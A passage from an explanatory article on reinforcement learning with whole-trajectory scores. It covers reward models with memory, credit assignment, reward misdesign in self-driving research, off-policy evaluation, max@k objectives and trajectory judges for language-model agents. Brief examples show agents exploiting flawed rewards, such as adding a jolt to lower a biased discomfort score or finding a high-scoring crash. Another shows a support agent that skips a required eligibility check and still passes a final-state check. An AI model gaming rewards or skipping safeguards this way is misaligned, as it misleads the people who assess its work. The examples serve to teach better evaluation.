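|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
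| 8 | 8 | 8 |

The second and third rides contain the same jolts in a different order. Their sums are equal, so the formula predicts an even split, although the passenger clearly prefers the second ride. Adding a clock to the state would let the last jolt count for more, but it would not solve the problem, because the passenger cares whether the first jolt was 1 or 8 when the last jolt is 1, but not when it is 8. Those two first jolts would therefore need different rewards in the first case and equal rewards in the second.

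*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists the peak-end rule among several biases that make earlier events affect the judgement of later ones. People can also have good reasons to take the past into account, such as an earlier request for coffee that the state doesn't record. The difference matters because an agent trained on a model that fits biased scores will learn the bias. If a passenger scores a ride's discomfort as the average of its worst and last jolts, a ride that stops right after a jolt of 8 has a discomfort of 8, and adding a jolt of 4 lowers it to 6. An agent trained on a perfect model of this passenger would learn to add the extra jolt.

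### A reward model with a memory

Early and colleagues adapted a branch of machine learning called multiple instance learning, in which the learner sees labels for bags of items but not for the items themselves. Here each trajectory is a bag labelled with its score, and each step is an item whose reward the learner never sees. Simple methods of this kind ignore the order of the items. To capture order, Early and colleagues added a hidden state h, which the model updates at every step:

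h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})

The score is still a sum, but each reward can now depend on the past through h. The learner has to discover both the memory and its update rule, as with a learned reward machine, but here the memory is a list of numbers instead of one of finitely many states. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that learns what to keep and discard. It reads a trajectory step by step, predicts a reward for each step and adds up the predictions. Training reduces the squared difference between this total and the true score.

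The researchers tested the approach on five tasks. In the first four, an agent moved around a plane for 100 steps and could see only its own position:

- Timer: a treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- Moving: the treasure zone slides left and right.
- Key: the treasure pays only if the agent has already collected a key.
- Charger: the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
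- Lunar Lander: a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

They compared a model without memory to three LSTM models. The results for the Key task show that predicting a trajectory's score well is not the same as recovering its rewards:

| Model | Squared error, whole score | Squared error, per-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
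| LSTM that predicts each reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as a direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts only totals had the lowest error on the whole score. To get per-step rewards from it, the researchers subtracted its prediction for each prefix from its prediction for the prefix one step longer. These rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. The last model in the table was the best on average across all the tasks. It receives the current step directly, so its hidden state only needs to store information about the past.

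Early and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the model's hidden state, which provided the memory they needed. With the best reward model, agents performed almost as well as those trained with the true rewards and hidden information. They did better on Timer and Lunar Lander, perhaps because the learned rewards and memory were easier to learn from. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the LSTM models learned to stay on the pad, but only those trained with the best model reliably learned to hover afterwards.

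Programs supplied all the scores in these experiments. The researchers imitated human error by swapping scores between trajectories in the four simpler tasks. On nearly every measure, the best model outperformed the memoryless model with correct scores until at least 30% of the best model's scores were swapped. However, random swaps are easier to average out than a bias that all evaluators share. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers were enough for the hidden state, which a designer working with human judgements would not know.

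### Models that weigh the important moments

The Preference Transformer changes how the rewards add up as well as what they depend on. It replaces each trajectory's sum in the preference formula with

Σ w_t r_t

where the reward r_t depends on everything up to step t and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment being judged. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both. If all the weights are 1 and the rewards ignore the past, this is the standard formula. For the passenger in the example, the model could put most of the weight on the worst jolt and the last one.

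Kim and colleagues tested it with human judgements, which they supplied themselves. They made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, in most cases within ten minutes. The table shows scores averaged over eight runs. The first two rows are scaled so that an expert scores 100, and the third gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | True reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
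| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain was largest in the mazes, where a good judgement depends on which way the robot is heading. With the Preference Transformer, a one-legged robot also learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A memoryless reward failed at this because it can't depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed.

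Kim and colleagues also generated comparisons with a program that always chose the segment with the higher total true reward. Its labels often differed from the human ones, and in some easy tasks the older methods did better with the program's labels. Results based on programmed scores, including those of Early and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method learns from people.

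The Preference Transformer trains the agent on the rewards r_t without the weights w_t, so the agent maximises a different total from the one fitted to the human choices. In the main experiments, the agents also had no memory, even though their rewards depended on the past. The reward model uses only as many recent steps as a judged segment contains, so it can't reward an agent for using a key that it picked up before those steps. The Minecraft reward model that Murphy describes has a similar limit, since it scores only the latest frames. It was trained on a large collection of videos paired with text and needed no human scores.

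*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar design to numerical scores. Its agents received one score for every 5 to 500 steps, calculated as the sum of the squared rewards, the square of their sum, or a smoothed version of their maximum. The new method beat the alternatives in most environments, and methods that assume a plain sum did much worse when the score was close to a maximum. When the score was a plain sum, the new method did about as well as the best of these methods. The learned weights also fit the scoring rule, staying near 1 for sums and peaking at the steps with the highest rewards for maxima. But the hidden rewards were Markovian, so these experiments tested unusual ways of combining rewards rather than rewards that depend on the past.

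The transformer in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) ignores the order of steps in an episode unless the user turns on positional encoding, which tells the network where each step occurred. The paper recommends positional encoding for rewards that depend on history but leaves it off in its own experiments. Without it, the passenger's second and third rides would look identical to the network.

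*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces the human evaluator with tests on complete trajectories. For a simulated running robot, the tests check whether its body is upright, it stands tall enough and it reaches the target speed. The algorithm ranks two trajectories by how many tests each passes. If they tie, it compares them on the hardest tests, and then on measurements such as speed. One model learns from these comparisons to score whole trajectories, and a second model splits each score into per-step rewards.

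The designer doesn't have to choose weights for the different goals. In the running task, a robot trained with a handcrafted reward stayed upright but not tall enough, while the test-driven agent met both requirements at the same speed, though less steadily. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for variation in height. However, their final step fits a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so it relies on the summation assumption again. It can penalise unusual heights, but it can't measure how much the height varied over the run.

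### Dividing one score among many steps

Even when a single final score is correct, it gives the agent little help in finding out which actions earned it. Return decomposition, also called reward redistribution, turns the score into a reward for each step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, describe several versions:

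- RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final score and rewards each step by how much it changes the prediction. If picking up the key raises the predicted score from 0.2 to 0.7, that step earns 0.5.
- IRCR gives each state-action pair a reward based on the scores of the trajectories that contain it.
- RRD trains a per-step reward model to match the total score, using random samples of the steps.

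IRCR is simple, but it can give credit to actions that occur in high-scoring trajectories without contributing to the score. Suppose a robot that brews coffee and plays a jingle scores 1, while a robot that idles and plays the jingle scores 0. Averaging the scores of the trajectories containing each action gives 1 for brewing, 0.5 for the jingle and 0 for idling. RUDDER gives the jingle no credit if it doesn't change the predicted score, but it will assign credit wrongly if the prediction model is wrong.

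These methods have worked well in experiments, but Xu and colleagues note that they lack overall performance guarantees. The results that have guarantees require strong assumptions about where the scores come from.

Chatterji and colleagues, who study a single "good" or "bad" label per episode, assume that the label follows a logistic model. The designer supplies a list of numerical features φ(τ) for each trajectory, and unknown weights w turn them into a probability:

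P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(τ)))

The features can describe the order of events, so the model doesn't require a hidden sum of rewards. Even if the features do add up over the steps, the best policy may need memory because the logistic function is nonlinear. Suppose w·φ is −2 so far, and the agent can either leave it there or take an even gamble on adding or subtracting 2. Leaving it gives a 12% chance of a good label, and gambling gives 26%. If w·φ is +2 so far, leaving it gives 88% and gambling only 74%. The agent's best choice therefore depends on the total so far.

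Under this model, Chatterji and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly as √N over N episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound gets worse if some trajectories are almost certain to get the same label, because such labels carry little information. The algorithm may also be impractical to run, because it must search through policies with memory. They offer an efficient version for cases where a trajectory's features are the sum of its steps' features and the agent can explore every direction in the feature space. Its shortfall grows as N^(2/3), which for a million episodes is 10,000 instead of 1,000, before counting the other factors in the bounds.

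If the score is a hidden sum of per-step rewards plus noise, as Efroni and colleagues assume, the learner can estimate those rewards by linear regression. Xu and colleagues make the same assumption but work offline, where the agent has only a fixed log of trajectories. Their algorithm, PARTED, fits per-step rewards whose sums match the logged scores, then works backwards through the episode to estimate the value of each action. It subtracts a penalty wherever the data leave the rewards or transitions uncertain, so that the agent doesn't choose an action just because the log contains little data on it.

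If the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, PARTED's shortfall is at most about dH³/√N for N trajectories of H steps. Doubling the episode length makes this bound eight times larger, and offsetting that takes 64 times as many trajectories. The algorithm may need far less data in practice than the bound implies. The guarantee doesn't apply to scores like the passenger's, however much data there is, because no per-step rewards add up to them.

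### A wrong step with a right ending

*MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit assignment problem in a system where a language model answers mathematics questions in three roles. A Solver writes a solution, a Verifier checks it for errors, and a Corrector revises it if the Verifier reports one. Suppose the Solver is right, the Verifier wrongly reports an error, and the Corrector still ends with the right answer. If the whole trajectory gets one reward for its final answer, training reinforces the Verifier's false report.

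Averaging over many attempts can partly fix this. Suppose the Corrector ends with the right answer after 90% of false alarms. Accepting a correct solution always leads to a right answer, so acceptance still scores higher on average, although the agent needs many attempts to detect the difference. If the Corrector always recovers, the final score does not penalise the Verifier for false alarms.

MarsRL instead rewards each role separately. The Solver and the Corrector each earn a reward if their answer matches a reference answer. The Verifier earns a reward if it accepts a solution with the right answer or rejects one with a wrong answer. MarsRL therefore penalises the false bug report whatever the Corrector does.

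Before training, the checking and correcting slightly lowered accuracy. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the Solver alone got 86.5% right and the full system got 85.6%. After training, the Solver alone got 91.1% and the full system got 93.3%. Liu and colleagues didn't compare this method with training on a shared final reward, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from separating the rewards.

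The separate rewards also have a credit assignment problem, because they depend only on whether the solution's answer is correct. A Verifier loses reward when it finds a real gap in the reasoning but the answer happens to be right, and gains reward when it rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason. Fixing this would require judging the reasoning itself.

### Checking driving rewards against whole trips

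Judgements of whole trajectories are also useful when a designer has already written a per-step reward. The designer can add up the rewards along a few imagined trajectories and check whether the totals rank them sensibly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 in detail, often after asking the researchers for missing information. Nine of the 10 gave enough information to calculate the totals.

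The simplest check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

A further check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the probability of success p at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

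For example, suppose a successful trip has a total reward of 10, a crash halfway −20 and staying parked 0. Then p is 2/3, which means two successful trips for every crash. If the route is 10 km long, the car drives 25 km per crash, including the 5 km before the crash. Any car safer than that would get a higher reward on average than one that stays parked.

All nine reward functions failed this check. None required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. A car could meet even the strictest one's standard while crashing 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated such drivers do. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be enormously wrong to change the conclusion. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

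Knox and colleagues argue that a designer shouldn't settle on a small crash penalty just because a large one would teach a beginner never to move. They see that as a problem with training, which shouldn't change the definition of good driving. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

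Knox and colleagues also found that reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than good outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. To find such problems, a designer can take a trajectory with some unwanted behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the total rewards. If the original has the higher total, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

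Designers usually seem to tune rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards until the trained car behaved acceptably. A reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm and the amount of training used in the tuning. With a stronger algorithm or longer training, the car may find a high-scoring crash that earlier versions missed.

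The checks work best when people clearly agree about which trajectory is better. Few people, whatever their interests, would prefer a trajectory that ends in a crash to one where the car stays parked. But people may disagree about how long to delay a passenger to give a cyclist a little more space, and a reward function can pass every check on crashes while making that trade-off in a way many of them would reject.

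## Estimating how good a policy is

The most direct way to estimate how well a policy does on a trajectory score is Monte Carlo estimation, which means running the policy many times and averaging the scores. This works for any score, however strongly it depends on the past.

The standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N, where N is the number of runs. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so 25 runs give a standard error of at most 0.1, regardless of how long each run lasts.

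*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the value of a state by averaging the returns of many trajectories that start there. When scores depend on the trajectory, the starting point must also include any earlier events that affect the score. For the coffee robot, "in the kitchen" is incomplete because a visit is worth more after a request than without one.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define values for histories in problems without the Markov property. For a trajectory score G, this gives

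v(h) = E[G(τ) | the trajectory begins with h]

To estimate v(h), an evaluator has to start each run from the history h, or at least from the memory that the score requires.

### Equal visits, unequal scores

Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing x or y each time, and scores 1 if both actions match. One policy chooses its first action by coin toss and then repeats it, so it always scores 1. Another tosses a coin for each action and scores 0.5 on average. Both policies choose x half the time at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure.

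When rewards are per-transition, an evaluator needs only the occupancy measure, but here no function of it can tell the two policies apart, because visit frequencies averaged over many runs don't show which visits happened in the same run. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) describe this limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* for convex reinforcement learning, which scores a policy by a possibly nonlinear function of how often it visits each state.

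### Reweighting old trajectories

Running a new policy to evaluate it can be dangerous or expensive. For example, a hospital can't try out an untested treatment rule on patients just to see how well it works. Off-policy evaluation estimates the score of a target policy π_e from trajectories already produced by a different policy, the behaviour policy π_b. The standard technique is importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the target policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy would.

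The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment responds in the same way to both policies, so its factors cancel when we divide one trajectory probability by the other:

ρ(τ) = P_e(τ) / P_b(τ) = product over t of [ π_e(a_t|h_t) / π_b(a_t|h_t) ]

Multiplying each logged score by this weight gives the right answer on average:

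E_b[ρ(τ)G(τ)] = Σ P_b(τ) × [P_e(τ)/P_b(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ P_e(τ)G(τ) = E_e[G(τ)]

This derivation doesn't use the Markov property, so it holds even if the transitions depend on the whole history, as they can in the model by Kar and colleagues. It does require overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take.

In the coin example, suppose the log comes from the policy that tosses twice, and the target is the policy that repeats its first result. The ratio for the first action is 0.5/0.5 = 1. For the second action, it is 1/0.5 = 2 if the action matches the first and 0 otherwise. Half of the logged trajectories have matching actions, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. A method that compared only how often the two policies take each action would use a ratio of 1 for both actions and return 0.5.

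If the agent collects rewards along the way, the evaluator can weight each reward separately:

E_e[Σ r_t] = E_b[Σ ρ_{0:t} r_t]

Here ρ_{0:t} is the product of the ratios up to step t. This per-decision version leaves out the later ratios because they average to 1. Given any history h, the expected next ratio is Σ π_b(a|h) × π_e(a|h)/π_b(a|h) = Σ π_e(a|h) = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents this result for processes that may depend on the complete history, so each reward can depend on anything that has already happened. But if a single score arrives at the end, its weight includes every ratio, and the per-decision version has no advantage.

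### How the weights grow

Long products of ratios make the estimates very noisy. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses x or y with equal probability for ten steps, and the target policy always chooses x. A logged trajectory has weight 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if all its actions are x, and 0 otherwise.

A trajectory scores 1 if all ten of its actions match. The weighted score is 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 1,024 − 1 = 1,023. A standard error of 0.1 requires 1,023/0.01, or about 102,000 trajectories, of which only about 100 have nonzero weight. With a log of 1,024 trajectories, there is a 37% chance that none consists entirely of x, which makes the estimate 0. If two trajectories do, the estimate is 2, although no trajectory can score more than 1.

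Now suppose the score is additive, with a reward of 1/10 for each x. The always-x policy again scores 1, but the evaluator has more ways to weight the data:

| Score | Weights | Variance | Trajectories for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions match | Whole trajectory | 1,023 | 102,300 |
| 1/10 for each x | Whole trajectory | 1,023 | 102,300 |
| 1/10 for each x | Per-decision | 60 | 6,000 |
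| 1/10 for each x | Single-step | 0.1 | 10 |

The per-decision weight for the reward at step t is still a product, and it reaches 1,024 at the last step. The single-step weight is how often the target policy takes an action in a given state at a given step, divided by how often the behaviour policy does. The target policy always chooses x and the behaviour policy chooses it half the time, so each x has a weight of 2. The single-step weight works here only because the reward for x doesn't depend on earlier actions.

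The gap widens quickly with the number of steps. With 20 steps, estimating the all-match score takes about 105 million trajectories. Estimating the additive score, which gives 1/20 for each x, takes five trajectories when single-step weights are used.

### What a better estimator can and cannot fix

The variance of 1,023 comes from ordinary importance sampling, and other estimators can do better on this problem. To find out how much better, Kallus and Uehara derived efficiency bounds. An efficiency bound is the smallest mean squared error, multiplied by the number of trajectories, that a well-behaved estimator can achieve as the log grows. Without the Markov property, the bound is

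var(v₀) + Σ E_b[ρ_{0:t}² × var(r_t + v_{t+1} | history and action)]

With the Markov property, the single-step ratio replaces the product ρ_{0:t}, and values depend only on the current state.

The variance inside the sum measures how unpredictable the next reward and the next value are. In the ten-step example, the actions determine both, so the bound is 0. An evaluator who knows the scoring rule can work out without any data that ten x's score 1.

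No estimator can avoid this problem when rewards are noisy. Suppose ten matching actions score 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The bound is then 1,024 × 0.25 = 256, so even the best estimator needs 25,600 trajectories for a standard error of 0.1. It needs that many because estimating the success rate of all-x trajectories this precisely takes about 25 of them, and only one in every 1,024 logged trajectories is all-x. If each x in the additive version instead earns a reward of 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, the bound is 0.2, and 20 trajectories are enough.

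Kallus and Uehara prove that the bound for Markov problems grows no faster than the square of the number of steps if the single-step ratios stay below a fixed limit. Without the Markov property, the bound grows exponentially if the two policies remain sufficiently different and the outcomes remain noisy. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) shows that when the rules of a Markov process also stay the same over time, an evaluator can learn from a few very long trajectories. Researchers still build on these assumptions; *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes Markov transitions and a discounted sum of rewards.

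Adding memory to the state makes a history-based reward Markovian, but it doesn't necessarily make the policy easier to evaluate. Kallus and Uehara point out that using the whole history as the state leaves the bound unchanged, because the single-step ratio for a history equals the product of the ratios at each of its steps.

A small memory can have the same problem. For the all-match score, the agent needs to remember only whether its actions so far were all x, all y or mixed. After ten steps, the target policy always reaches the "all x" state, while the behaviour policy reaches it in one of 1,024 runs on average, so the single-step ratio is still 1,024. The limit on the ratios doubles with each step, so the guarantee of slow growth no longer applies.

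Memory helps if logged trajectories often reach the remembered states. Suppose the score is 1 if the last two actions match. The memory then holds only the previous action. The quarter of logged trajectories that end in two x's each get a weight of 4. The variance is 3, and 300 trajectories are enough. An evaluator can check whether a memory is useful by counting how often logged trajectories reach each of its states.

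### Getting more out of a log

A doubly robust estimator combines importance sampling with a model that predicts values. Huang and Jiang (2020), in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, give its formula for ordinary MDPs. With histories in place of states and no discounting, it becomes

V̂(h₀) + Σ ρ_{0:t} [ r_t + V̂(h_{t+1}) − Q̂(h_t, a_t) ]

Here V̂ is the predicted value of a history, and Q̂ is the predicted value of taking an action after it. The estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the logged data to correct its errors. In the ten-step example without noise, if the model correctly predicts a score of 1, there are no errors to correct and the variance is 0. If the model instead predicts 0.9 as long as all actions so far are x, the estimate is still right on average, but a standard error of 0.1 requires about 1,000 trajectories, a hundredth of the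 number required by importance sampling alone.

Another option is to use the value model alone. Fitted Q-evaluation does this by learning values from the log with the Bellman equation. This avoids the large weights but can be badly biased where the log has little data, according to *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. For a history-based score, the model also needs the relevant memory as an input, or it will give every kitchen visit the same value.

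An evaluator can also leave out the ratios for states where the choice of action doesn't affect the expected return. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, do this by setting those ratios to 1. If only the last two of ten actions affect the score, this removes eight ratios and reduces the variance from 1,023 to 3. It also reduces a distortion in logs with trajectories of different lengths, such as hospital stays, where longer trajectories tend to get smaller weights. When scores depend on history, an action may matter after one history but not after another, so the evaluator has to take the memory into account when judging which states are relevant.

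More surprisingly, replacing the behaviour policy's true probabilities with the frequencies in the log can improve the estimate. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses x half the time, but x appears in 60 of 100 one-step trajectories. If x always scores 1, using the true probability gives an estimated score of 60 × (1/0.5)/100 = 1.2 for a policy that always chooses x. Using the observed frequency gives 60 × (1/0.6)/100 = 1, which is correct.

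*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) found that using action frequencies estimated from the log, instead of the behaviour policy's true probabilities, often reduced the error in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. With large logs, making the estimated frequencies depend on earlier states and actions reduced it further, even though the behaviour policy had no memory. This is because a finite log can contain chance correlations between steps that a memoryless estimate can't correct for. However, the method is biased for small logs, and a flexible model of the behaviour policy can overfit.

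None of these methods guarantees a believable estimate. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) used hospital records to evaluate two policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each trajectory had a single reward at the end, which depended on whether the patient survived. One policy came from a published system called the AI Clinician, and the other never gave patients intravenous fluids or drugs to raise their blood pressure. The estimates suggested that both policies were better than the doctors' decisions, and that withholding these treatments from every patient was especially good.

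Matsson and Johansson reject that conclusion as clearly wrong. Such an error could arise if doctors withhold treatment from patients who look well, for reasons missing from the records. Those patients' good health would then make the no-treatment policy look better than it is. Importance sampling assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and no one can confirm this from the record alone.

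Evaluators can at least check the weights, commonly by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative. If one trajectory has a weight of 1,024 and the others have 0, the effective sample size is 1. Matsson and Johansson add a check that doctors can interpret. Their model predicts treatment decisions by comparing each patient with ten cases from the data. These comparisons show what kinds of patients account for the differences between policies.

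### The whole distribution of scores

An average can hide rare disasters, so an evaluator may also want the median, the variance or the average of the worst 5% of scores. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate all of these from one log. For any level ν, they add up the weights of the trajectories that score ν or less and divide by the number of trajectories:

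F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σ ρ(τ_i) × [1 if G(τ_i) ≤ ν, otherwise 0]

This estimates the probability that the target policy scores ν or less. The table applies it to a log of four trajectories:

| Score | Weight | Chance of this score or less, behaviour policy | Chance of this score or less, target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

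The target policy has an estimated average of 6 and a median of 5. It is less likely than the behaviour policy to score as low as 2, but more likely to score 5 or less.

Four trajectories are far too few for a reliable estimate, so Chandak and colleagues also calculate confidence bounds. They bound F at several values of ν, then use these to bound F between those values, since F can't fall as ν rises. The resulting band contains the whole true curve with a chosen probability, so bounds on the mean, median and variance all hold at once.

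Chandak and colleagues present the method for discounted returns, but the derivation works for any score that can be calculated from the logged trajectory. The method doesn't require the Markov property, but it does require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and its variance grows exponentially with trajectory length.

Methods that assume the Markov property can be much more efficient. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) proves that its method accurately recovers the distribution of returns if the log covers the states and actions that the target policy reaches. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the full distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need to estimate only the average. To use these methods with a history-based score, an evaluator has to add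 the memory to the state, and the log then has to cover these expanded states.

### Choices that change the answer

A policy's trajectory score can vary widely depending on how the evaluator sets up the test. The length of the test matters more than it does with discounted rewards. If γ is 0.99, everything after 459 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight, so the evaluator can safely stop there. Trajectory scores have no such cutoff in general. In the earlier vaccine example, whether serving one country first is judged a good policy depends on when the evaluator checks, so a report should state both how long the test ran and when the evaluator assessed the policy.

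When there are several stakeholders, it is most useful to publish each stakeholder's total reward in every trajectory. Readers can then apply their own welfare function, either before averaging (ESR) or after (SER). They can't recover the ESR from each stakeholder's average alone, and a welfare score alone doesn't show which stakeholders did badly.

Estimating the SER from only a few trajectories can also bias the result. Chance differences between the stakeholders' average totals tend to make the minimum of those averages too low, as in Vamplew and Foale's example with random payments.

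*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) analyses this effect for objectives that depend on how often an agent visits each state. In one of its examples, an agent leaves its starting state for one of two rooms and stays there forever. Suppose the agent chooses the room by a coin toss, and the penalty for uneven visits is the sum of the squares of each state's share of discounted time. With γ = 0.9, the starting state gets 10% of the time and one room gets 90%, so every trajectory has a penalty of 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If the shares are first averaged over infinitely many trajectories, each room gets 45%, and the penalty is 0.415.

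If the evaluator pools K trajectories before calculating the penalty, the expected penalty is 0.415 + 0.405/K, which is 0.456 for ten trajectories and 0.419 for a hundred. The difference remains here however long the trajectories are, because the agent never leaves its room, although Mutti and colleagues had suggested that it fades when trajectories are infinitely long.

The number of trajectories also affects which policy is best. Mutti and colleagues tested an agent that had to spread its visits evenly over three states in six steps. The best policy for a single trajectory used memory and achieved an even spread every time, while the best policy for the average over infinitely many trajectories acted randomly and sometimes produced an uneven spread. They argue that an investor should care about the single trajectory, because a trading strategy can be used only once in the real world. *Solving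 General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) turns the single-trajectory problem into an ordinary MDP by tracking the agent's past visits, then searches ahead for good actions.

### The best of k attempts

Sometimes only the best of several attempts counts. For example, a language model may write ten versions of a program when its user needs only one that works. The max@k score is the expected highest return among k attempts.

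The value of k can reverse a ranking. Suppose a safe method pays 0.5 with probability 0.9, a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.25, and both otherwise pay nothing. The table shows the expected best result if the agent uses the same method for every attempt:

| Attempts | Safe method | Risky method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.4995 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.944 |

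If the attempts are independent, an evaluator can calculate max@k from F, the cumulative distribution of single scores, because the probability that all k attempts score ν or less is F(ν)^k. If the agent learns from earlier attempts and changes its approach, the attempts are no longer independent, and the evaluator has to treat each set of k attempts as one long trajectory.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that the best policy may need to adapt in this way, even when each individual reward is Markovian. With two attempts in the example above, the best fixed plan is to try each method once, for an expected best result of 0.588. An adaptive agent can try the safe method first. If it succeeds, the agent already has 0.5 and tries the risky method next. If it fails, the agent tries the safe method again. The expected best result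 is then 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.608.

The gain is small here, but Poiani and colleagues construct problems where, for large k, adapting to earlier results improves the expected score by about 24%. The non-adaptive policies in their comparison may still follow a different plan on each attempt, which makes them harder to beat.

The agent only needs to track the attempt number, the current step, the current state, the best return from earlier attempts and the reward collected so far in the current attempt. With this information, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy efficiently, although finding an exactly optimal one is NP-hard.

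Learning such a policy when the environment's rules are unknown takes about k times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, because the learner has to estimate the probability of rare successes more precisely. A result that occurs in 1% of attempts contributes little to the average attempt but appears in almost 10% of sets of ten. Like other agents that track accumulated rewards, this agent also has to observe its returns while it is in use. For example, a programmer's tests can supply them between attempts.

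## Scoring the trajectories of language-model agents

Language-model agents now browse websites, write code and operate desktop programs, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Developers need to score these runs to compare and train agents. They increasingly use trajectory judges, which are models that read the record of a run and rate how well the agent did.

These agents already have the memory that the coffee robot lacked. The model chooses each action after reading a transcript of the user's request, its own earlier actions and the results its tools returned. The transcript therefore serves as the state, and any score computed from it is formally Markovian. (This holds only approximately if the software shortens old parts of the transcript to save space.)

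Computing the score is the hard part because nobody can write a formula for "the agent did nothing the user would object to". A judge instead has to find the few steps that matter in a long record and interpret what the user wanted.

Some effects also don't appear in the record. In a case from the Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025), an agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size, so a judge given only screenshots couldn't confirm the result. *VeriCUA* (2026) reduces this problem by inspecting the live application. On a set of smartphone tasks, its verdicts were correct 90.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a judge that used screenshots. But inspecting an application still doesn't reveal effects outside it, such as what a misdirected email did to the person who received it.

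### One refund, three verdicts

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, issue the refund and reply. Suppose a customer is entitled to a full refund, and the agent pays the right amount without checking eligibility. The refund and the reply are the same as in a correct run, but the agent has skipped a safeguard that protects the company. Three common ways of grading give different verdicts:

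| Method | What it examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Whether the database shows the right refund | Pass |
| Step-by-step grading | Whether each step was correct when the agent took it | Four steps correct, refund wrong |
| Full-trajectory judgement | Whether the whole run followed the request and the procedure | Fail |

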